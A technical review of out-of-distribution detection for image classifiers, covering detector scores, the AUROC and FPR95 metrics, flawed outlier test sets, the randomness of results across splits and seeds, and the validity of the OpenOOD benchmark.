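# Benchmark validity and reproducibility in out-of-distribution detection research

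## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned to tell apart. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if it belongs to none of them. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that confidently labels a picture of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contained nothing related to crabs. A detector is an additional rule meant to flag such inputs so that a person can look at them or the system can fall back on something safe. Images of the listed classes are called in-distribution (ID), and all other images are called OOD, or outliers.

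Related work on anomalies and novelty goes back decades, but the current line of research starts from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It appeared at a conference in 2017, so people call it the 2017 baseline. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and introducing the practice of reusing existing image collections as outliers. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a shared benchmark for comparing detectors, estimates that hundreds of papers have followed.

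### From classifier to detector

A neural network processes an image in layers. The last layer but one (the penultimate layer) produces a list of numbers called the feature vector, $h(x)$; in ResNet-50, a widely used network, it has 2,048 entries. The final layer takes weighted sums of these features and produces one number per class, the logits:

$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

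$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

A detector takes some quantity from this chain, reduces it to a single score $S(x)$ and compares the score with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the image passes as ID; otherwise the detector flags it as OOD. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ using ID images alone, at the level where 95% of them pass, so the detector wrongly flags one ID image in twenty. Some papers define their scores so that high means OOD, but in all the formulas below high means ID.

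All but one of the detectors described below are post-hoc, meaning that a user can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. Many other published methods change the training itself. Wang and colleagues list some that redesign the loss and others that add outlier images.

### The maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score available, the probability of the predicted class:

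$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

One objection to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is that the softmax has no entry for "none of these". Its probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. An even spread, such as 10% for each of ten classes, would still let the detector flag the object, but the exponential in the softmax makes even spreads rare. A lead of 5 in the logits makes one class about 148 times as probable as another. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

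The baseline still works because a detector only needs the two groups' scores to differ. Real digits got even higher probabilities than the noise, and MSP ranked a digit above a noise image about 90% of the time. With a classifier of small photographs and scene images as the outliers, the figure was 95%. The paper also used MSP to find ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

### Detectors that read the logits

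ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps MSP and adds two adjustments. The first divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

The second shifts each pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises this score, $\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \log S(x;T))$, and scores the altered image. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers. With $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0012$, the share of one outlier set that a network accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

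The maximum logit score skips the softmax: $S(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues for it on the grounds that MSP can fail when a classifier has many similar classes. The classifier may split the probability for a picture of a dog among several breeds, which lowers the MSP and causes the detector to flag a familiar dog. Logits are unnormalised, so a high logit for one breed does not lower the logits for similar breeds. On the ranking measure above, using the maximum logit made almost no difference on a ten-class problem (an average of 90.22% against 90.08%), but it raised the average from 76.0% to 85.8% on a problem with 365 kinds of scene.

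Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits at once. Their score is the negative of a quantity called the energy, which at a temperature of 1 comes to:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)}$$

The energy score reflects the overall size of the logits, which MSP discards and which tends to be larger for ID images. For example, logits of (10, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 0) give the same probabilities, with 98.7% for the first class, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Their energy scores are about 10 and 5. Liu and colleagues show a real case in which an ID photograph and an OOD picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

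### Detectors that read the features

The final layer also discards information. ResNet-50 reduces 2,048 features to 1,000 logits on a thousand-class problem, so an image's features can change in many directions without changing any logit. Feature-based detectors recover some of this information by using the features themselves, and several also use the logits.

The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class. From the training images it computes a mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then scores

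$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix rescales distance so that a step counts for more in directions where features vary little. The full version also changes the input pixels slightly, much as ODIN does, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. In one of the paper's tests, these additions raised the share of outliers rejected at the usual threshold from 54.5% to 96.4%.

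In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed a correction to the plain distance for outliers that resemble the training classes. The features of these outliers stood out in about 120 directions and looked ordinary in all the others. The plain distance adds up every direction, so the ordinary ones obscured the difference. The relative Mahalanobis distance is $\mathrm{MD}_k(x) - \mathrm{MD}_0(x)$, where $\mathrm{MD}_k$ is the distance to class $k$ and $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training images regardless of class. Subtracting $\mathrm{MD}_0$ nearly cancels the ordinary directions. The score is again the negative of the minimum over classes. However, the plain distance did slightly better on a large pre-trained network that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on the ID classes.

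Both distances assume that each class forms a Gaussian cloud in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of that assumption on their own network's features, and the features failed it. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and takes the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

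$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for a ten-class problem. On average, nearest neighbours beat the Mahalanobis distance, but the results varied widely with the type of picture. Mahalanobis accepted 9% of pictures of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, and 84% of pictures of places, compared with 48%.

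ViM combines the two sources. It finds the directions in which training features vary most and measures the length $r(x)$ of whatever part of an image's features falls outside them. An image with a large leftover is suspect even if its logits look normal. Wang and colleagues present the score as the probability of an extra, artificial "OOD" class, but it ranks images exactly as the energy score with a penalty would:

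$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} - \alpha\, r(x)$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the leftover on the same scale as the largest logits.

Two further detectors alter the features and then compute the energy score as usual. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reports that outliers often activate a few ResNet-50 features very strongly, which pushes up the logits. Its method, also called ReAct, caps every feature at a ceiling $c$, replacing $h$ with $\min(h, c)$. The ceiling is typically set so that 90% of features on ID images fall below it. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which sets the smallest features to zero, often 90% of them. Its scaling version also multiplies the remaining features by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the features before and after the smallest are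 removed. On ResNet-50 with four outlier sets, the average share of outliers accepted was 67% for MSP, 58% for energy, 31% for ReAct and 23% for ASH with scaling. With pruning alone, ASH still accepted 50%, so most of its gain came from the rescaling.

The Gram-matrix detector uses much more of the network. A Gram matrix records how strongly pairs of channels within a layer respond together. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) sorts 21 detectors by the information each uses and lists this one among the few that draw on layers from shallow to deep.

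Training with outliers is a different approach because it changes the classifier itself. In Outlier Exposure, the best-known version, the network trains on a large set of outlier images as well as the ID ones, and the training loss pushes its probabilities on the outliers towards an even spread. This gives MSP a contrast between ID images and outliers that it otherwise lacks. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a ten-class network accepted 51% of test outliers with plain MSP and 8.5% after Outlier Exposure. Such results leave open how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers, and Zhang and colleagues require the two to share no classes.

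### AUROC and FPR95

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four outliers 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first three ID images score higher than all four outliers, and the last scores higher than two. The ID image therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of outliers accepted as the threshold moves. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but less informative about how a detector performs at a particular threshold.

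FPR95 sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, then measures the share of outliers it also accepts, so lower is better. With only four ID images, accepting 95% means accepting all four, and the threshold has to drop to 0.4. Two of the four outliers score above that, so FPR95 is 50%. This is a poor result for a detector whose AUROC looked respectable, and it is due to a single low-scoring ID image.

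The two measures can rank detectors differently. On a ten-class network with house numbers as outliers, Liu and colleagues report that energy had a better FPR95 than MSP (35.6% versus 48.5%), but MSP had a better AUROC (91.9% versus 91.0%).

Papers also differ over which class they call "positive", and this affects some of the metrics. Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive, as do the papers on energy, nearest neighbours and ASH, so a false positive is an outlier accepted as ID. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, so FPR95 is the share of ID images the detector flags when its threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of outliers. For the eight images above, catching every outlier means flagging every image that scores 0.6 or lower, including one of the four ID images. FPR95 is therefore 25% under this convention, compared with 50% under the first.

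AUROC stays at 87.5% whichever group is treated as positive, because swapping the groups also reverses the scores, so the same pairs are ranked correctly. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does change, because precision, the share of items called positive that are positive, depends on how common positives are. In one test by Hendrycks and Gimpel, outliers outnumbered ID images two to one. MSP had an AUPR of 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive, where random guessing would have scored 33% and 67%. AUPR and FPR95 figures are therefore hard to compare when the choice of positive group isn't reported.

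### The image collections, and two kinds of shift

Most experiments start from one of three ID datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same resolution, but in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related animals or household objects. It is a subset of ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 classes. The class names come from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary of English. Researchers often take outliers for ImageNet-1K from the other classes in ImageNet-21K.

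Outliers vary in difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near-OOD because they are also small photographs of single objects, such as bottles and apples. Images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, are far-OOD because neither their content nor their look resembles the training images. ImageNet has 1,000 diverse classes, which makes resemblance hard to judge, so Zhang and colleagues group its outlier sets by how badly existing detectors perform on them. This is practical but a little circular, because "near" then means hard for the detectors of 2023, without any direct measure of resemblance.

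The word "distribution" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and Gimpel asked whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. Taken literally, that includes a blurry photograph of a dog when all the training dogs were sharp. Later work distinguishes semantic shift, where the image shows something outside the training classes, from covariate shift, where the class stays the same but the style, quality or source of the image changes. Zhang and colleagues treat the blurry dog as ID, and a good system should still classify it as a dog. Many test sets contain both kinds of shift. For example, images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in what they show and also in colour, framing and texture, so a high AUROC on them does not show which difference the detector responded to.

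### What a valid benchmark has to do

The most basic requirement for a benchmark is that its outliers are outliers, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) hold in *In or Out?* that an OOD test image must not contain an ID class anywhere, including in the background. A label from the source collection does not guarantee this, since a picture labelled "sky" may have a plane in it. Such mistakes can favour weaker networks as well as add noise. In one of their examples, an empty desert road has a pole beside it, and "pole" is an ImageNet class. A strong network that recognises the pole gives the image a high score and is marked wrong for accepting an outlier, while a weaker network that misses the pole is marked right. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many images containing ID classes in Places and Textures, two of the four outlier sets behind the ReAct and ASH figures above.

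A benchmark must also reward the ability it is meant to measure. If the aim is to detect new classes, a detector should gain nothing from reacting to blur or from flagging ID images just because they are hard to classify. This is harder to ensure than clean labels, because an image's score does not show what caused it.

Finally, the ranking has to carry over to settings outside the benchmark to be of much use in choosing a detector. Krumpl and colleagues ran their 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, and found that no detector was best on all of them. A change of network can matter even more. In Sun and colleagues' results for ReAct, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 85.0% on Textures with ResNet-50, ahead of MSP at 79.6%. With MobileNet, a lighter network trained on the same 1,000 classes, MSP scored 77.3% and Mahalanobis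 33.1%, well below chance.

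## Why were papers hard to compare, and what did OpenOOD change?

A detector's AUROC depends on both the ID classes and the outliers used to test it. In *CSI*, Tack and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and scored images with MSP. The AUROC was 88.6% with house numbers as the outliers, 90.7% with shrunken scene photographs, 85.8% with CIFAR-100 and 75.4% with blends of CIFAR-10 test images. MSP would therefore average about 90% in a paper that used only the first two sets and about 81% in one that used only the last two.

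Researchers made this choice in many different ways. Zhang and colleagues charted the test set-ups of more than 100 recent papers from the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and found no consistent pattern in the datasets used. Some of the papers used datasets with known faults. According to Zhang and colleagues, the inconsistency continued after the first version of OpenOOD came out in 2022. Their chart doesn't show how much each choice affected the reported scores.

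Part of the variety comes from open-set recognition, a neighbouring field with the same goal. Its papers usually divide one dataset in two, for example by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as outliers. Both parts then share a source and a style, so a detector gets little help from superficial differences, but the resulting problem is small and has few classes. Zhang and colleagues complain that the two fields developed their methods separately and that each compared them on its own benchmarks.

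*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the first version of the benchmark, lists further obstacles. Some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well. Some tests had become so easy that scores passed 99%, where a rise from 99.2% to 99.4% meant little. Papers that shared a benchmark could still prepare the images differently. Zhang and colleagues add that some researchers tuned their detectors on the test outliers, which can inflate a result even when everything else matches.

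### Test sets with resizing errors

Liang and colleagues released two of the most popular outlier sets for CIFAR classifiers alongside ODIN. Each has 10,000 images, one set drawn from the scene photographs in LSUN and the other from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small pictures. The images had to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, and Tack and colleagues found that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in them. A detector could therefore flag the images by their noise, regardless of what they showed.

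To find out how much this mattered, Tack and colleagues built a score that uses no neural network and knows nothing about classes. It starts from the total variation of an image, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in N} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the set of neighbouring pixel pairs, so a noisy image has a high total variation and a smooth one has a low total variation. The score measures how far an image lies from the average of the $M$ training images. With a minus sign, so that high means ID, it is:

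$$S_{\text{smooth}}(x) = -\left|\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{TV}(x_m)\right|$$

This crude statistic beat MSP on both sets. Tack and colleagues then made replacement sets with a correct resizing operation, and the statistic did about as well as chance on them. The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. Rotation prediction is an older method that trains a network to recognise how far an image has been rotated. CSI, the paper's own method, trains a network to tell each image apart from other images and from rotated copies of itself.

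| Method | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, fixed | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness, no network | 95.7 | 44.1 | 90.5 | 52.8 |
| MSP | 90.7 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| Rotation prediction, no class labels | 89.2 | 77.7 | 90.5 | 83.2 |
| CSI, no class labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| CSI, with class labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 |

MSP's scores fell slightly after the repair, while those of the newer methods fell more. On the ImageNet images, CSI with class labels led MSP by 7.9 points before the repair and 5.0 points after it, so the noise had exaggerated the improvement but didn't account for all of it. The change of images may account for part of the drop, because the repaired ImageNet set draws on 26 classes and the old one had 200. The old and repaired LSUN sets are more comparable because both cover ten kinds of scene, and on them CSI's lead shrank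 from 5.6 points to 4.6.

The smoothness score also reached 85.9% on SVHN, because images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in appearance as well as content. It reached only 52.1% with CIFAR-100 as the outliers, so CIFAR-100 is a much better test of whether a detector responds to what an image shows.

### How much of a score is chance?

Even on fixed datasets, scores vary by chance. In open-set recognition, they also depend on which classes the researcher chooses as outliers. There are 210 ways to choose six of CIFAR-10's ten classes for training, and about $5 \times 10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 of ImageNet's 1,000. Papers typically averaged their results over three to five random splits. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, knew of no theoretical or empirical reason for that number and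 investigated whether it was enough.

They began with MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and took five class splits from an earlier paper. For each split they trained 100 networks with different random seeds, which determine details such as the initial weights and the order of the training images. MSP's AUROC differed between splits, as everyone had assumed, but it also varied a good deal within a single split.

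The main experiment covered five methods:

- MSP
- temperature scaling, which is ODIN without the pixel shift
- ODIN itself
- OpenMax, which replaces the softmax with a layer that has an extra "other" class
- Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions while randomly switching off parts of the network

Kirchheim and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on each of four colour datasets, with a new random split and seed each time. To imitate a published experiment, they then drew five of the 1,000 results for each method, averaged them, and noted which method came first. They repeated this 10,000 times.

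Five splits were too few to identify the best method reliably, because temperature scaling, OpenMax and ODIN each had a substantial chance of winning a draw on all four datasets and with every metric. The results were closest to chance on Tiny ImageNet when scored by AUPR with outliers as the positive group. Every method, including the baseline, won more than 15% of those draws, while choosing a winner at random from the five methods would give each 20%.

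Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many simulations a significance test (Welch's t-test, at the 5% level) needs to distinguish two methods. Comparing five methods pairwise on four datasets gives 40 pairings. Five or fewer simulations were enough for only six of these, and for some even 1,000 were too few. They propose drawing new splits and seeds until the difference between two methods is statistically significant.

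These figures may overstate the problem for a careful paper. Welch's test treats the two sets of scores as independent, but a paper that runs all its detectors on the same splits can compare them split by split, which cancels out differences in difficulty between splits. Even with five splits, the same three methods usually finished ahead of the other two, but a small lead for first place was very weak evidence that a method was the best.

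Taking outliers from another dataset removes the randomness of choosing which classes are outliers, but not the randomness of training. Kirchheim and colleagues trained MSP classifiers on CIFAR-100 classes with 1,000 seeds and tested them with SVHN and random noise as outliers, and the AUROC again fluctuated significantly. OpenOOD gives a rough idea of how much this matters for different detectors, because Zhang and colleagues trained every network three times on three of its four standard benchmarks and published the standard deviation across the runs.

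The deviation is small for simple detectors. MSP's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. The deviation on the same test was 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis detector and 4.8 points for the Gram-matrix detector. The worst case was OpenGAN, which trains a generator and a discriminator on the classifier's features. Its far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 54.6%, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points.

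Some differences are clearly larger than this noise. Nearest neighbours reached 90.64% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which puts it clearly ahead of MSP. However, six other detectors (MSP, temperature scaling, OpenMax, energy, maximum logit and ReAct) all fall between 87.1% and 88.1%. MSP leads energy by 0.45 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.3 if the runs are independent, so three runs are too few to tell which is better. A standard deviation from three runs is also a rough estimate, since for normally distributed scores its 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it.

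All the post-hoc detectors used the same three trained networks, so comparing them network by network would be more precise than comparing their published averages. Anyone can do this, because OpenOOD offers the networks for download.

### How the benchmark works

The first full version of OpenOOD appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. It had nine benchmarks: one for anomaly detection in photographs of manufactured goods, four for open-set recognition, and four for OOD detection. Yang and colleagues ran 35 methods from these fields in one code base, with the same network for all methods on a given dataset and a common training schedule. Version 1.5, released in June 2023, concentrates on OOD detection and supports 40 methods. Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in October 2024.

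OpenOOD 1.5 specifies which ID images to use for validation and testing. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it uses 1,000 of the 10,000 test images for validation and the remaining 9,000 for testing. For ImageNet-1K, it uses 5,000 of the official validation images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. It also adds ImageNet-200, a subset of 200 of the 1,000 classes, for researchers who lack the compute to train on the full set.

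OpenOOD then specifies which datasets supply the outliers. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and Textures contains close-ups of patterns. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand. iNaturalist contains photographs of species, and OpenImage-O contains images selected from the large Open Images collection.

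| ID dataset | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |
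| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | none | 1,763 images from OpenImage-O |

Each near-OOD group includes a set from the same source as the ID images. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the Tiny Images collection. The groups therefore have the main advantage of open-set recognition without its small number of classes. Zhang and colleagues left out the two sets with resizing noise. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, they also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlapped with the ID classes.

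Zhang and colleagues chose training outliers for CIFAR that would be separate from the test outliers. They started with the 800 ImageNet classes outside Tiny ImageNet, used the WordNet hierarchy to drop 203 classes related to CIFAR's, and called the remaining 597 TIN-597. For ImageNet-200, they use the other 800 ImageNet classes as training outliers. They supply none for ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find images that don't overlap with the test sets.

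Validation outliers also have to belong to different classes from the test outliers, although some test outliers come from the same collections. A detector with adjustable settings uses whichever setting gives the best AUROC on the validation images. This search is optional in the code and off by default.

For every post-hoc detector, the classifier is trained for 100 passes through the data with the ordinary classification loss, in three independent runs. The exception is ImageNet-1K, where the benchmark uses a single run with a ready-made ResNet-50 from torchvision, the model library that accompanies the PyTorch software. For methods that change the training, Zhang and colleagues used the original authors' published networks where possible and otherwise fine-tuned the torchvision network for 30 passes.

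OpenOOD reports AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, and its main results are average AUROCs for the near and far groups. Each dataset counts equally in its group's average, so NINCO's 5,879 images carry as much weight as SSB-hard's 49,000. Two further benchmarks, called full-spectrum, also test on ID images with changed style or quality.

OpenOOD's shared evaluator code downloads the test sets and scores a network in about a dozen lines of Python. OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has a table for each of the six benchmarks, and researchers can submit new methods through the project's code page.

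### What changed between the two versions

In the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues ran every method only once, which they acknowledged as a weakness. Zhang and colleagues identified a more serious fault. Methods that train on outliers had used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, although Tiny ImageNet was also one of the near-OOD test sets. The network could therefore learn the classes it would later have to flag, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

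Some methods scored poorly despite this, which one would expect to inflate their scores. In the first version, Outlier Exposure scored 76.4% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, well below MSP's 86.9%. MCD, which also trains on outliers, scored 25.7%, far below chance. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary. In version 1.5, with TIN-597 as the training outliers, Outlier Exposure reached 94.8% and MCD 91.0% on the same kind of test.

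The likely reason is that the Tiny ImageNet training set also contains CIFAR classes. A method that treats every extra image as an outlier would then learn to treat some ID images as outliers too. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the extra data was not purely OOD and that most of the methods were not tuned for such a mixture. The exception, UDG, supports this explanation, since it filters ID images out of the extra data before using it and scored 91.9% in the first version. The benchmark's conclusion about a family of methods therefore depended on a single choice of training data.

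Another discrepancy is the energy score's 71.3% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 in the first version, where the maximum logit gets 81.0%. The two detectors are closely related, because the energy score of a 100-class network can exceed the maximum logit by at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Their ImageNet results in the same version are 0.1 points apart, and in version 1.5 they get 80.9% and 81.1% on CIFAR-100. An error in the code or the settings explains the gap better than chance does. Version 1.5 fixed some bugs, although its paper does not mention this case. A shared table of results saves researchers from rerunning old methods, but anyone who copied the 71.3% into a new paper would have made their own detector look better against the energy score than it was.

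Yang and colleagues also counted ID images as positive, unlike Zhang and colleagues, so readers should not compare the two versions' FPR95 figures directly.

### What the benchmark leaves open

The near-OOD and far-OOD groups are less clearly defined than their names suggest. Version 1.5 groups ImageNet's outlier datasets by detector performance. The first version divided them differently. It counted only Textures, MNIST and SVHN as far-OOD, and that group did not include iNaturalist, OpenImage-O or two datasets that version 1.5 no longer uses.

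The regrouping affects which detector looks better. On the first version's near group, nearest neighbours scored 80.8% and MSP scored 69.3%. On version 1.5's near group, nearest neighbours scored 71.1% and MSP scored 76.0%. Changes to the code may have contributed, but a more specific possible explanation is the removal of ImageNet-O. Its creators chose images that fool a ResNet-50 with the MSP detector, and the first version tested MSP on a ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues criticise a rival library, PyTorch-OOD, for including ImageNet-O for this reason. The replacement, SSB-hard, has a contamination problem.

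For CIFAR, the groups are based on image content, and the near group is not always harder. MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-100 is higher for the near group (80.3%) than for the far group (77.8%), and the same is true of temperature scaling and energy. Outlier Exposure has a wider gap (88.3% versus 81.4%). Zhang and colleagues attribute its near-OOD result to the resemblance between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, which share no classes but both come from ImageNet. Keeping the classes separate therefore prevents a method from learning the test classes, but the test outliers can still resemble those used in training.

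Instead of using fixed groups, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv take outliers from ImageNet-21K and sort them into levels of difficulty using the detector's own scores. Zhang and colleagues object that this requires running nearly all of ImageNet-21K through every model, and that two detectors would be tested on different images at the same level. Both objections are fair, but with fixed groups, a set may be hard for the detectors used to define the group and easy for a new one.

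Relying on one network is a larger concern. Most of the ImageNet-1K results come from a single ResNet-50 with torchvision's original weights and have no standard deviations. ASH leads ReAct by 78.2% to 77.4% on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200, ReAct's standard deviation over three runs was 1.0 points, so another training run might well reverse the order. The choice of weights also matters. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, report that torchvision's later weights classify ImageNet more accurately but detect outliers significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues tested some post-hoc detectors on two other architectures, but their main ImageNet-1K table includes only the ResNet-50.

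Version 1.5 also leaves out detectors built on generative models, which learn what ID images look like without needing a classifier. Zhang and colleagues say they excluded these methods because nobody had shown that they scale to ImageNet and because they were generally less competitive. Results that Tack and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 partly support the second reason. Two generative models that scored images by plain likelihood had an AUROC of 8.3% on SVHN, so they nearly always ranked house numbers as more ID-like than CIFAR-10 images. Correcting for the complexity of each image raised one of them, Glow, to 95.0%. On CIFAR-100, however, the corrected version reached 73.6%, well below the 85.8% for MSP with a labelled classifier. The best detector of 2023 was probably not among the excluded methods, but OpenOOD's results cannot be used to judge whether generative detectors have become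 competitive since then.

The benchmark also covers only image classification. Zhang and colleagues tested three simple detectors on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, with textures and scenes as the outliers. The AUROCs ranged from 39.7% to 63.7%. Energy was the best of the three on scenes and the worst on textures. The experiment was small, but it gives little reason to expect OpenOOD's results to carry over to other tasks.

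### OpenOOD in 2026

OpenOOD is still being developed, but its official version has not changed for three years. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, an automatic copy of the code page from June 2026, still lists version 1.5 as the latest release. Contributors have expanded the code to more than 60 methods, including many post-hoc detectors that are not in the 2023 results. A hidden note in the page's source mentions a version 2.0 that would cover text and models that combine vision with language, but it had not been released by then. The latest news item on the leaderboard's front page dates from June 2023.

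There are clear signs that other researchers use the benchmark. pytorch-ood, the library that Zhang and colleagues had criticised, now includes OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark, and its example loads the same ResNet-50 weights. Xiong and colleagues report their results on version 1.5. By March 2026, the Scopus database listed 150 citations of Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper.

However, citations are a poor measure of compliance, because a paper may cite OpenOOD for its code or definitions and still choose its own test sets. Nobody appears to have repeated the 100-paper survey to see how many now follow the protocol. The choice of test sets matters for ImageNet, where many papers, including those on ReAct and ASH, have used an older group of four outlier sets: iNaturalist, Textures, Places and SUN (another collection of scenes). OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark includes only iNaturalist and Textures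 from this group, both as far-OOD, so an average over the older four doesn't measure performance on SSB-hard or NINCO.

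## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning on known outliers?

Researchers know which outliers a benchmark contains and can adjust a detector to them. Most detectors have adjustable settings, such as ODIN's temperature or ReAct's activation ceiling, and some learn thousands of weights from outlier images. If researchers choose these values using images from the test sets, the score partly reflects knowledge that a user would not have, because nobody chooses in advance the outliers a detector will encounter in use.

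Tuning on some images from an outlier test set and testing on the rest only partly removes the advantage of tuning on known outliers. It prevents gains from memorising particular images, but both groups come from the same collection. A detector that has learned to recognise house numbers will also flag house numbers it hasn't seen before, which is weak evidence of how it will treat other outliers.

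### Tuning ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN separately for each outlier set. They used 1,000 of the set's images to try ten temperatures between 1 and 1,000 and 21 pixel shifts between 0 and 0.004, and kept the combination with the lowest FPR95. They then tested ODIN on the remaining images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each outlier set its own shift size, and proposes a way to choose the shift without any outliers.

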